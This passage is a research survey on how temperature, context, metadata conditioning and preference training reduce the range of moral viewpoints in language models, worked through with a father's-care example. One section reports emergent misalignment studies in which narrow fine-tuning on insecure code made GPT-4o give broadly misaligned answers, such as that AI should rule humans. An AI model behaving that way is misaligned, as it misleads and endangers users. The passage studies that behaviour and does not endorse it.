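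This remains a hypothesis. The check leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat, and none of the chess models lets us separate diversity from skill. The two successful models also stopped at about the same level, so the third may have reached the limit of how well such a small model can play blindfold.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with errors they could control. They built a web of facts about fictional people and places, then generated text from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on this text answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, even though each of its 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the true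 answer and the other 80 give many different false ones, so the true answer can still be the most common.

### Errors and reasonable disagreement

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem describes the same effect among people. Suppose 11 judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If the judges all studied under the same teacher and always rule alike, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as one judge. If they are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than one judge.

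Eleven teacher models may be much closer to one judge than to 11 independent ones, since the ten models in the previous section's council mostly leaned the same way.

On some moral questions, a model gives better advice when sampling favors the majority answer. Suppose 5% of the exemplars, perhaps from an angry forum thread, tell the daughter to empty her father's bank account while he is in hospital. Sampling at T = 0.5 reduces that advice to about 0.3% of answers.

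The same formula removes the answers of the 10% who would have the father move in with his daughter. These people hold a different view of what children owe their parents, rather than having tried to recommend paid help and made a mistake. The formula uses only how common each answer is, so it reduces the weight of a reasonable answer as much as that of an equally rare cruel one.

Scoring answers one at a time will not reveal the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, several answers can be equally good. If all three verdicts on the father's care earn the full reward, a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that gives all three. A developer who lowers the temperature will see fewer bad answers to questions like the one about the bank account, and no drop in score when two of the verdicts on the father's care disappear.

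*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) trained classifiers to identify the moral values expressed in texts, with an additional layer that learned how each annotator interpreted them. This substantially improved predictions of individual annotators' labels, which would not have happened if the annotators had disagreed only through random slips. Their differences were therefore at least partly stable, and so would not average out as slips do. The differences might still be consistent mistakes, and naming the values in a text is a different task from judging conduct. But a developer who treats every departure from the majority label as noise discards something a model can learn.

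### How context changes the mixture

So far each source has kept the same weight whatever the prompt contains. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption and write the mixture as

f̄(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) f_i(y|x)

where g(i|x) is the probability that a text beginning with x comes from source i. A source gains weight when the prompt resembles what it usually writes. By Bayes' rule, its new weight is its old weight times how often it produces such a prompt, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

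Suppose the daughter mentions that she owes her father everything, and that people who would take a parent in use this phrase ten times as often as people who favour the other options. Their weight rises from 0.1 to 1, while paid help stays at 0.6 and the care home at 0.3. After rescaling, the probabilities are 53% for moving in with her, 32% for paid help and 16% for the care home. Lowering the temperature now makes moving in with her more likely, where before it had almost eliminated that answer. At T = 0.5, it would be the model's answer 69% of the time.

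The model still retains the minority view, but produces it mainly for people who already write like those who hold it. A daughter who writes about her job and her father's falls is less likely to get the argument from duty, though she may need it more because she has not considered it.

Weighting by context can also improve accuracy. In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a speciality and made the experts write more about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects. They argue that this can work even when non-experts share misconceptions that would defeat a simple vote, provided that knowledgeable sources write more about their subject than others do. That condition may not hold in ethics.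 For example, a father who wants to stay in his house may never have published anything, although companies that run care homes write a great deal about them.

Chess again shows how much context can change a model's behavior. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, fine-tuned a chess model on human games paired with written descriptions of each player's style. Without a prompt, the model castled queenside in 13% of its games against Stockfish. When the prompt told it to castle queenside and then attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94%. The model always played its highest-scoring legal move, so the increase came from the prompt changing which move scored highest, not from random sampling.

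Something similar happens with moral language. Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, gave models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families 3,000 short scenarios and asked them to justify a moral verdict as a liberal or as a conservative. He then used three dictionaries to count words associated with each moral foundation. In 49 of 60 comparisons, the shift matched what research on American liberals and conservatives predicts, with more care and fairness words for the liberal prompts and more loyalty, authority and sanctity words for the conservative ones. In the other 11, the shift was smaller than one percentage point. Simmons ran the models at temperature zero, so a prompt can change a model's moral vocabulary even when sampling allows no variety.

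Those models are old, and counting words cannot distinguish a faithful argument from a stereotype. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), assigned personas also changed the verdicts of newer models such as GPT-4o. Authoritarian-right personas judged most harshly, and libertarian-left ones were more lenient. Yet *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often give similar answers under different personas. On political survey questions and Moral Machine dilemmas, the groups that disagreed most in real life were mostly not the ones whose personas disagreed most. A model may be able to imitate roughly how a conservative is supposed to sound without reproducing how far conservatives differ from other people on a particular question. Post-training can also make a model harder to steer.

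### Labelling exemplars by source

If a model has to infer the source from the prompt, a developer could make this easier by labelling each exemplar with its source during training. A letter might begin with the columnist's name, and a forum post with the name of the community. The model could then learn which views go with which source, and a user could ask for a source's view by putting its label in the prompt.

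In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this with web addresses. They put each document's domain at its start for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would learn to work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary one while using a third less data. It answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's, an imageboard known for offensive posts. Tests with scrambled addresses suggest that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, so a consistent code might be enough to label a moral exemplar.

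The test closest to the problem of competing views uses facts that differ by country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked models the same question about two countries, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the preferred answer changed correctly with the country. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles, one with labels for the web address, country and continent and one without, and gave both models the labels at test time. Training with labels raised the rate of correct switching from 6.0% to 7.8% in one-billion-parameter models and from 21.4% to 24.1% in three-billion-parameter models. Even the models trained with labels usually failed to switch correctly, and model size made a far bigger difference than labels.

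Labels in training can also make a model worse at completing short, unlabelled prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, divide prediction into two steps: inferring from the prompt what kind of source the text comes from, and continuing the text as that source would. A model that often sees labels gets less practice at the first step. To test this, they generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices, and labelled half of the training strings with some or all of those choices. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string to complete. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, compared with 7% for one trained with three of the five labels and 0% for one trained with all five. Given 25 symbols,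 the model trained with three labels did slightly better than the one trained without labels, at 88% against 82%.

None of these three experiments used moral views. A direct test would train two models on the same varied set of moral exemplars, one with the sources labelled and one without, and compare their answers to open questions and to prompts that name a source. The grammar results are a reason to include very short questions. If they carry over to ethics, the model trained with labels could represent filial duty well when a user names a tradition or describes her family at length, but miss it more often than the other model when the only hint is a single line about a father who has fallen twice.

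## How preference training turns a small majority into a near-uniform answer

A model that imitates its exemplars should, in theory, give each view as often as they do. Preference training instead raises the probability of the answers raters prefer. If developers optimize strongly enough for reward, even a slight preference among raters can lead the model to give one view almost every time. Recruiting raters who disagree doesn't prevent this, because their disagreement only makes the difference in reward smaller.

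### From a split vote to a near-uniform answer

Suppose 100 raters of many ages, faiths and countries compare two well-written letters to the daughter. Of these raters, 55 prefer the letter that recommends paid help at home, and 45 prefer the one that recommends the care home. RLHF usually converts such choices into rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

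P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A reward gap of ln(55/45), about 0.20, gives the observed 55%. Ten thousand raters who split the same way would give the same gap, measured more precisely. The rewards contain no information about who was in the minority or why they disagreed.

The language model then learns to earn a high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the *base model*, here the model as it was before preference training. The objective is to maximise

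E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the model in training and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved from the base model. A larger β weakens the penalty and so increases the pressure towards high reward. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is 1/β here.) As Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the model that maximises this objective is

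π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Each answer's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same optimum.

When we compare two letters, Z(x) cancels out, and the odds between them are the base odds times exp(β × gap). If the base model is equally likely to write either letter, the odds in favour of paid help are (55/45)^β. At β = 1, the model recommends paid help 55% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. This rises to 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20. Sampling at a low temperature would sharpen a 55 to 45 split in the same way, but preference training builds the sharpened odds into the model, so they appear even at a temperature of 1.

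This happens because the objective has no term that rewards the model for giving the 45 raters' preferred answer in proportion to their number. Moving from an even split to 98% raises the average reward by about 0.10. At β = 20 the penalty for that move is only 0.03, so the move improves the objective overall. At β = 1 the penalty would be 0.60, more than the gain in reward, so the model stays near the even split.

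In practice, reward models may learn a much smaller gap. Dierking and colleagues fitted reward models to simulated raters who split 55 to 45, with one judgment per question, and the typical gap was at most about 0.01. With a gap of that size, β = 20 would leave the majority view at 55%, and reaching 88% would require β = 200. Values that high are plausible, because GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000.

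### What a single score hides

Raters may disagree because they judge by different standards, but the Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random variation around one shared score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded differences between raters *hidden context* and prove that pooling the raters' choices ranks the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

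Suppose a third letter urges the daughter to take her father in. Of 100 raters, 55 care most about both people keeping their own lives, and they rank paid help first, the care home second and moving in last. The other 45 care most about safety, so they rank the care home first, because it has staff day and night, then moving in, then paid help. If raters compare every pair of letters equally often, paid help wins 55% of its comparisons. The care home wins 45% against paid help and 100% against moving in, an average of 72.5%.

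The care home therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters ranked paid help first. No three scores can reproduce all these results, and the best fit puts the care home about 0.53 above paid help. With β = 10 and a base model that is equally likely to recommend each option, the trained model would recommend the care home more than 99% of the time. When raters saw only two letters, the same β gave paid help 88%, so adding a third letter that nobody ranked first reversed the result.

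Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The scores for paid help would then have a wide spread, because 55 raters put it at the top and 45 at the bottom. A developer could use the spread to find contested questions, but would still have to decide how the model should answer them.

### Why better training does not restore the lost views

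Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a model all but ignores the minority's preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective itself causes the problem, rather than a poor reward model or a clumsy training algorithm. They find that under common settings, even a perfectly trained model, with unlimited computing power and good data, would give nearly all its answers from one *mode*, or cluster of similar answers. Improving the training would bring the model closer to that narrow result.

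Their calculation uses the same odds formula. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 1,000 the optimal model is more than 10^43 times as likely to give the higher-reward answer. A difference of 0.1 could easily come from how a reward model scores phrasing.

If all three letters to the daughter get the same reward, exp(β r) is the same for each, and their relative probabilities stay where the base model put them. A base model that assigns 60% to paid help, 30% to the care home and 10% to moving in keeps those shares at every β. Increasing β therefore doesn't make a rare view more common when raters consider it just as good as the common one.

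A rare view can overtake a common one if raters prefer it slightly. Suppose the base probability of moving in is one-sixth that of paid help. Moving in then needs a reward lead of ln(6)/β to become equally likely. At β = 10, that lead is 0.18, which it would have if about 54% of raters preferred it. At β = 1,000, the lead needed is less than 0.002. A strongly trained model can therefore settle on a view that was rare in its pretraining text, and a different group of raters could have made it settle on another.

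*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimal model gives every answer a probability above zero as long as the base model does. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, which seems to contradict the conclusion here. The proof is correct and uses the same solution, but it allows probabilities as low as one in 10^43, and no user will ever see an answer that rare. How often the model gives an answer matters for the daughter, and the proof sets no useful minimum for that.

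Training can also narrow a model further than the optimum requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which each answer is either right or wrong. The ideal result is a model that gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. To reach it, the model has to learn the right probabilities wherever a sentence could continue in different ways. Repeating a single right answer is much easier, because the model only has to learn one next word at each step. When a model cannot represent the ideal exactly, strong pressure pushes it towards repeating one answer. This prediction is qualitative and does not estimate how much variety a given model will lose.

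### Remedies that change what the model aims for

If the training objective causes the near-uniform answers, the remedy is a different objective. At β = 1, the ordinary objective reproduces the raters' 55 to 45 split if the base model favours neither answer, but if the base model recommends paid help 80% of the time, training raises this to 83%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this bias to the KL penalty and propose *preference matching*. In its simplest form, the model maximises its average reward plus the Shannon entropy of its answers. The optimal answer probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), which gives 55 to 45 whatever the base model favoured.

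Matching a population's opinions preserves the harmful ones too. If 5% of raters prefer a letter telling the daughter to empty her father's bank account over a single good alternative, the model can be expected to recommend the harmful letter 5% of the time when choosing between the two. Entropy is also calculated over letters rather than viewpoints, so two differently worded letters recommending paid help would together get twice the share of an equally rewarded letter recommending the care home.

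GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a different change, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). A developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and every answer above it gets a bonus that makes up for a low base probability. If all three of the daughter's options pass, and the base model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, then at β = 10 the care home gets a bonus of 0.07 and moving in gets 0.18, so each option ends up with a probability of one third. Answers below the threshold keep their old reward, so the advice about the bank account stays rare. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, the method raised both quality and diversity. However, it too works on individual answers, not viewpoints.

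*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. Rare outcomes then receive more reward each time they appear, and the model converges on producing each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. This works well if the ratios between rewards are meaningful, but the ratios between Bradley–Terry scores are not, because adding the same number to every score changes the ratios without changing any of the predicted preferences.

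Another approach preserves the raters' disagreement by training several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) learns a set in which, for any two answers, the share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the three-letter case, 11 of 20 reward models could rank the letters as the 55 raters do, and the other 9 as the remaining 45 do. Together they would reproduce the raters' split on every comparison exactly, which no single score can do. Each reward model would be used to train a separate language model. Choosing one of these language models at random for each conversation would produce advice for paid help 55% of the time and for the care home 45% of the time, even if each model always gave the same advice. The method does not require knowing which rater made which choice. Halpern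 and colleagues report that it improves calibration, meaning that the reward models' split comes closer to the raters' split. However, no conversation would produce the argument for moving in, because no rater ranked it first.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2026) uses no rewards. It trains a model to imitate answers drawn from many distributions, such as one person's opinions, given a description or a few examples of each. The paper reports that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. Its method improved steerability and brought answers closer to the intended distributions on datasets held out of training. Because the model imitates the answers it sees, the method does not by itself favour the better-argued letter among several that express the same view.

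### A target for how often each view appears

The remedy that Dierking and colleagues proposed in October 2026 keeps the reward and adds a *pluralism target*, written q, which states how often each viewpoint should appear in a model's answers to a given question. The developer chooses q separately from the reward. Training then maximises

E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the distribution of viewpoints in the model's own answers. The last term penalises the model when p departs from the target, and a smaller η makes this penalty stronger.

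Dierking and colleagues prove two results about the optimum, assuming every answer expresses exactly one viewpoint. The first is that the target changes only how often each viewpoint appears. If ordinary training would make a clear, kind letter about the care home ten times as likely as a muddled one with the same viewpoint, it remains ten times as likely. This also solves the problem of paraphrases, because splitting one letter into several equivalent ones doesn't change the viewpoint's total probability.

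The second result gives the new shares:

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, with α = β/(β + η)

Here s is a viewpoint and p_RLHF(s) is its share under ordinary training. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of the ordinary and target distributions, rescaled to add up to one. In the 55 to 45 case at β = 10, ordinary training gives 88% and 12%. With an even target and η = 10, α is one half. Because the target is the same for both views, each new share is proportional to the square root of the ordinary share. The square roots of 0.88 and 0.12 are about 0.94 and 0.35, so the majority view falls from 88% to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.35), or about 73%.

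Reducing β from 10 to 5 in ordinary training would also have given 73%, but it would have weakened the pressure against muddled letters too. The target weakens only the pressure between viewpoints. The table shows the majority view's share as β rises, with η fixed at 10 and the target even.

| β | Ordinary training | With the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% |
| 20 | 98% | 79% |
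| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |
| rising without limit | 100% | 88% |

With the target, the minority view never falls below 12% in this example. Dierking and colleagues show that every view with some weight in q keeps a positive share however large β becomes, but that share can be tiny. If 90% of raters preferred paid help, the minority's share would approach about 3 in 10 billion with η still at 10, and 10% with η at 1. The target therefore protects minority views only if its penalty is strong enough for the most lopsided question on which the developer wants to keep several views.

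### The first test of stance-distribution matching

To apply the theory, Dierking and colleagues built a training method called *stance-distribution matching*. One language model identifies prompts relevant to a chosen value. Another rates each answer's stance on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced or neutral. The method tracks recent ratings and gives extra reward to answers whose stance is rarer among them than in the target distribution.

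They tested it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about everyday decisions that can reveal a preference between two opposed cultural values. In one run, the reward favoured competition and material success, while the target was a spread of attitudes to hierarchy, with most weight at the extremes. The model's average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%. On hierarchy, the KL divergence between its stances and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24, where zero is a perfect match. In the other run, the reward favoured enjoyment over restraint, and the target was an even split between individual autonomy and loyalty to the group. The average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Progress was smaller in this run partly because many questions involved both pairs of values, so the reward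 conflicted with the target.

These two runs show that a model can become one-sided on one value while moving closer to a chosen spread on another. They do not show how much variety the target preserved, because Dierking and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point and did not report a matching run with the reward but no target. The language model that rated stances during training also rated the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning its rating patterns. Dierking and colleagues also did not test whether the trained models could still argue for a view on request. This omission is important because their experiments on one-sided fine-tuning use the same questions.

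The method also departs from the theory by pooling stances over all the prompts that concern a given value, because estimating a distribution for every prompt would take many samples. A model could therefore meet an even target by always recommending paid help for an ageing father and always putting the family first when someone asks about a wedding. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling as arguably the more natural goal, because users as a whole would still encounter both values. But everyone with the daughter's question would get the same answer, and the method was supposed to prevent that narrowness.

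The choice of scale can hide a view altogether. The test counts responsibility for one's immediate family as individualist, and loyalty to a larger group as the opposite. A letter urging the daughter to take her father in could therefore be scored as individualist, just like a letter urging her to protect her career. An even split on this scale would not guarantee that anyone hears the argument from filial duty.

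Both targets also gave no weight to a rating of 4, so a reply that set out both sides without favouring either would earn less reward for its stance than a one-sided reply. In the second run, such neutral or balanced answers fell from 24% to 14%. This illustrates the conflict between distributional and Overton pluralism. For someone making a single decision about her father, one reply that explains three options may be more useful than a one-in-three chance of hearing the option she had not considered.

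### Which answers should be uniform, and who sets the rest

Developers can reply that post-training is meant to narrow a model's answers, and Dierking and colleagues accept that it should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. However, strong pressure, like a low temperature, removes minority views along with cruel advice. If the base model gives both answers equally often, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts advice that 95% of raters reject from one answer in twenty to almost none, but it also turns the 55 to 45 split over the father's care into 88 to 12. No single β suits both questions, because lowering it everywhere to protect the minority view also lets the cruel advice through.

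This objection is a good argument for strong pressure on many answers. Whether a list of care costs adds up is a matter of fact, and the model should get it right every time. It should also always refuse to help someone take a parent's savings. A letter should be clear, take the father's falls seriously and be honest about the costs, whichever option it recommends. None of these aims requires the model to prefer paid help to the care home, so the objection does not justify narrowing that choice. Applying a target only to contested questions, while still using the ordinary reward to train for quality, would keep most of the benefits of post-training.

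Wu and Bodhwani consider a concentrated distribution appropriate when the reference population strongly agrees. That is a reasonable starting point, but broad agreement can come from prejudice, and a noisy minority can make a settled fact look disputed. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested, and therefore where a target should apply, using more than raters' votes.

In the system that Dierking and colleagues tested, the developer chose the values, the scale and the target. A developer could give each of the daughter's three options a third of the answers, follow a national survey, or survey only people over 80, who may see the matter differently from their children. Each choice gives a different q, and all of them could be called pluralistic. Surveying narrower groups also makes the estimates less reliable, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A survey of 1,000 people divided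 into five age bands, two sexes and ten religions averages ten people per group.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we must first ask whom a system should be aligned for, and what others would lose as a result. He distinguishes the companies and users a system acts for from the people its behaviour affects. The father belongs to the second group, because the advice concerns where he will live. He may never use a chatbot, and nobody asked him to rate the letters. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs continuing institutions through which such people can contest the objectives, and that better engineering cannot replace these institutions. He doesn't say how they should set the numbers in a target. If a developer published the target, the questions it covers and the instructions to the judge, the people affected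 would at least have something specific to dispute.

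## Experiments that vary how many viewpoints or sources a model imitates

In theory, a model that imitates a varied set of exemplars learns all their views, and later stages of training remove most of those views. The cleanest test would change only how many viewpoints the exemplars express, keeping the base model, the moral questions, and the number and quality of exemplars fixed. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary something related, such as which side of a question the exemplars take, how many models wrote them, or who rated them.

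### Training on one side of a question

Dierking and colleagues, who proposed the pluralism target, also trained models on a single viewpoint and measured what the models lost. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two actions to choose between, which express opposite ends of one of six cultural values. The values come from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures and include individual choice versus group obligation, and enjoyment versus restraint. The decisions include whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and whether to defend your view against a team leader or defer to the leader's judgment. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them.

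For each value, the team trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per model. Each run used only 219 to 254 questions, and its exemplar answers all took the same side. The team ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the questions on other topics, to see whether the effects would spread beyond the training questions.

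They then tested each model in three ways. First, they asked each question neutrally to find the model's default answer. Second, they described one side and told the model to answer accordingly, counting a question as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. Third, they described a side and asked which answer matched it, again requiring the model to be right about both sides. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 on questions held out of training. The last column shows the effect of a later repair.

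| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting default is 50% by design, because the two runs for each value train towards opposite ends and their initial leanings cancel out.

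Default collapse happened early in training, with all three models choosing the trained side on nearly every held-out question well before they had finished one pass through the training set. It also spread to topics missing from the training set, such as family, where Llama-3.1 chose the trained side 99% of the time. Training a model to favour individual choice in questions about schools and hobbies might therefore also determine what it tells the daughter about her father. The shift carried over to written answers too, although the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, the average default moved from 4.0 to 6.1.

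After training, the models remained much more steerable in written answers than on multiple-choice questions. When steering failed on a multiple-choice question, the model gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. When told to argue against their training in written answers, the models scored 5.1 on a scale where 7 means full compliance, down from 6.3 before training. At one late checkpoint, the model picked the trained option under both instructions on almost every question, yet its written answers still leaned towards the side it was told to take. Much of the loss of steerability therefore seems to be a tendency to pick one kind of option from a pair. The daughter would ask for written advice, so the smaller decline better indicates what she would lose.

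The recognition score supports the same conclusion. Random guessing would get both halves of a recognition question right 25% of the time, but the model scored only 11%. A model that had merely forgotten what the values meant should score about 25%. More likely, the model kept choosing the trained answer regardless of what the prompt asked.

A model trained with DPO can become one-sided by default and still be steerable. The GPT-4.1 mini models became almost completely one-sided by default at every strength of training, but their steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest.

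The effect was weaker on real political disagreements. Dierking and colleagues took Pew Research Center survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree, and trained Llama-3.1 towards one group or the other. The model's default moved to the trained group's position on 93% of new questions. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, a much smaller drop than on CDEval, partly because it started so low. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two abilities don't always decline together.

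### A repair that restores access but not the default

To repair the one-sided models, Dierking and colleagues trained them further on recognition questions alone. Each original training question appeared twice, once for each side, with a description of that side and the answer that fits it. This was in effect a plural exemplar set with labels, since both answers had equal weight and each came with a description of the value behind it.

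As the table shows, steerability returned to 95%, slightly above its starting level, while the model's default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Written answers followed the same pattern. Exemplars of both sides, labelled by viewpoint, therefore let the model argue for either side again, but a user who asked an open question would still nearly always hear the same side.

The repair changed the default in at least one of the twelve runs, where the trained side's share fell to 35%. The exact figures may also be unreliable. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may have learned to handle that kind of prompt in particular. After the repair, seven of the twelve models put less than a fifth of their probability on the two answer letters, so their scores compare two unlikely outputs. The other five put at least half their probability there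 and averaged 95% on steerability, which suggests that the recovery is real.

### How far a few exemplars can reach

A more alarming example of the kind of spread seen from schools and hobbies to families is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

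Two comparisons from the insecure-code experiments matter for the choice of exemplars. In one, the user's request explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. Training on the same flawed code then did not produce broad misalignment, so the model had learned from the apparent purpose of the exemplar as well as its content. The other comparison varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Models that saw more distinct examples became more broadly misaligned, because all the examples showed the same kind of conduct.

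Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports, in models as small as half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the effect, which resembles the quick recovery of steerability in the repair experiment.

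These studies show that exemplars on one subject can affect a model's behavior on others. But secretly insecure code does not represent a reasonable viewpoint, and the studies did not measure how many moral views a model could express.

### Adding dissent to the preference data

Dierking and colleagues came closest to testing mixed exemplars when they flipped some of the labels in their RLHF experiment. In one set of runs, every comparison favoured the trained side. In the others, a random 25% or 45% of the training questions favoured the opposite side. They trained a reward model on each version of the labels, then used its scores to train Llama-3.1 at different values of β, which sets how strongly the model is optimised for reward.

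| Labels for and against the trained side | Default on the trained side, β = 5 | Default on the trained side, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75 to 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 to 45 | 47% | 70% |

Under strong pressure, the result was just as one-sided when a quarter of the labels favored the minority's answer. This was because reward models trained on the 75 to 25 labels still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly all questions, including new ones, so very little of the disagreement remained by the time the language model began training. When 45% of the labels favored the minority's answer, the reward models gave the two sides similar scores, and the language model shifted less.

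This is only a partial test of training on many exemplars. Each question had a single label, so the reward model was never trained on two people's conflicting judgments of the same case. The dissent was also random, whereas a real minority tends to dissent on particular subjects and for recurring reasons. Someone who believes in filial duty will disagree with the columnist about ageing parents and perhaps agree with her about holiday plans. Randomly flipped labels lack that pattern, which a model might otherwise have learned.

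The experiment lacks a comparison with SFT on the same mixed labels. If the theory of imitation is right, a model trained with SFT on exemplars split 75 to 25 should take the majority side about 75% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. RLHF on similar data gave 93%, but that figure is the share of questions on which the model gave the majority answer the higher probability. A perfect imitator with a 75 to 25 split on every question would score 100%, so a fair test would have to measure the probabilities themselves. Each setting also had only one run per value and side, so differences of a few points mean little.

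### Two teacher models or several sources

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested varied sources more directly by comparing Olmo 3 models that learned from different numbers of teachers. They asked each seven-billion-parameter version, from every stage of training, for 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. Their main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of those answers.

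The Think models were trained to imitate answers with written-out reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct models imitated a similar number of answers from a wider group of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. After this supervised fine-tuning, and before both lines went through DPO and reinforcement learning, the Think model had lost an average of 62% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct model had lost 38%.

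The results differ widely between tasks, so the average is weaker evidence for using more sources than it first appears. The table shows the share of the base model's diversity that each line lost on all tasks together and on three of them. XSum is a set of news articles to summarise. Karouzos and colleagues chose PRISM and WildBench to test whether training imposes one perspective on contested topics.

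| | Two teachers, after SFT | Several sources, after SFT | Two teachers, final | Several sources, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks | 62% | 38% | 62% | 66% |
| XSum | 80% | 37% | 80% | 82% |
| PRISM | 75% | 65% | 78% | 78% |
| WildBench | 52% | 61% | 48% | 65% |

The benefit of several sources was largest on tasks such as summarising news, and was only ten percentage points on PRISM. Karouzos and colleagues say the two-teacher model lost more diversity on every task, but by their own figures it lost less on WildBench and on a test of following instructions.

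A second measure also gives little support to the idea that more sources preserved more opinions. Karouzos and colleagues used a language model to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. A score above 1 means that the answers contradict one another more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the two-teacher model 1.04 after SFT, and the model with several sources 0.93. Compared with the two-teacher model, the model with several sources gave answers that were further apart in their embeddings but contradicted each other less. The differences are small, and contradictions can come from confusion as well as from a range of views, but contradiction is still a more direct measure of differing viewpoints than embedding distance.

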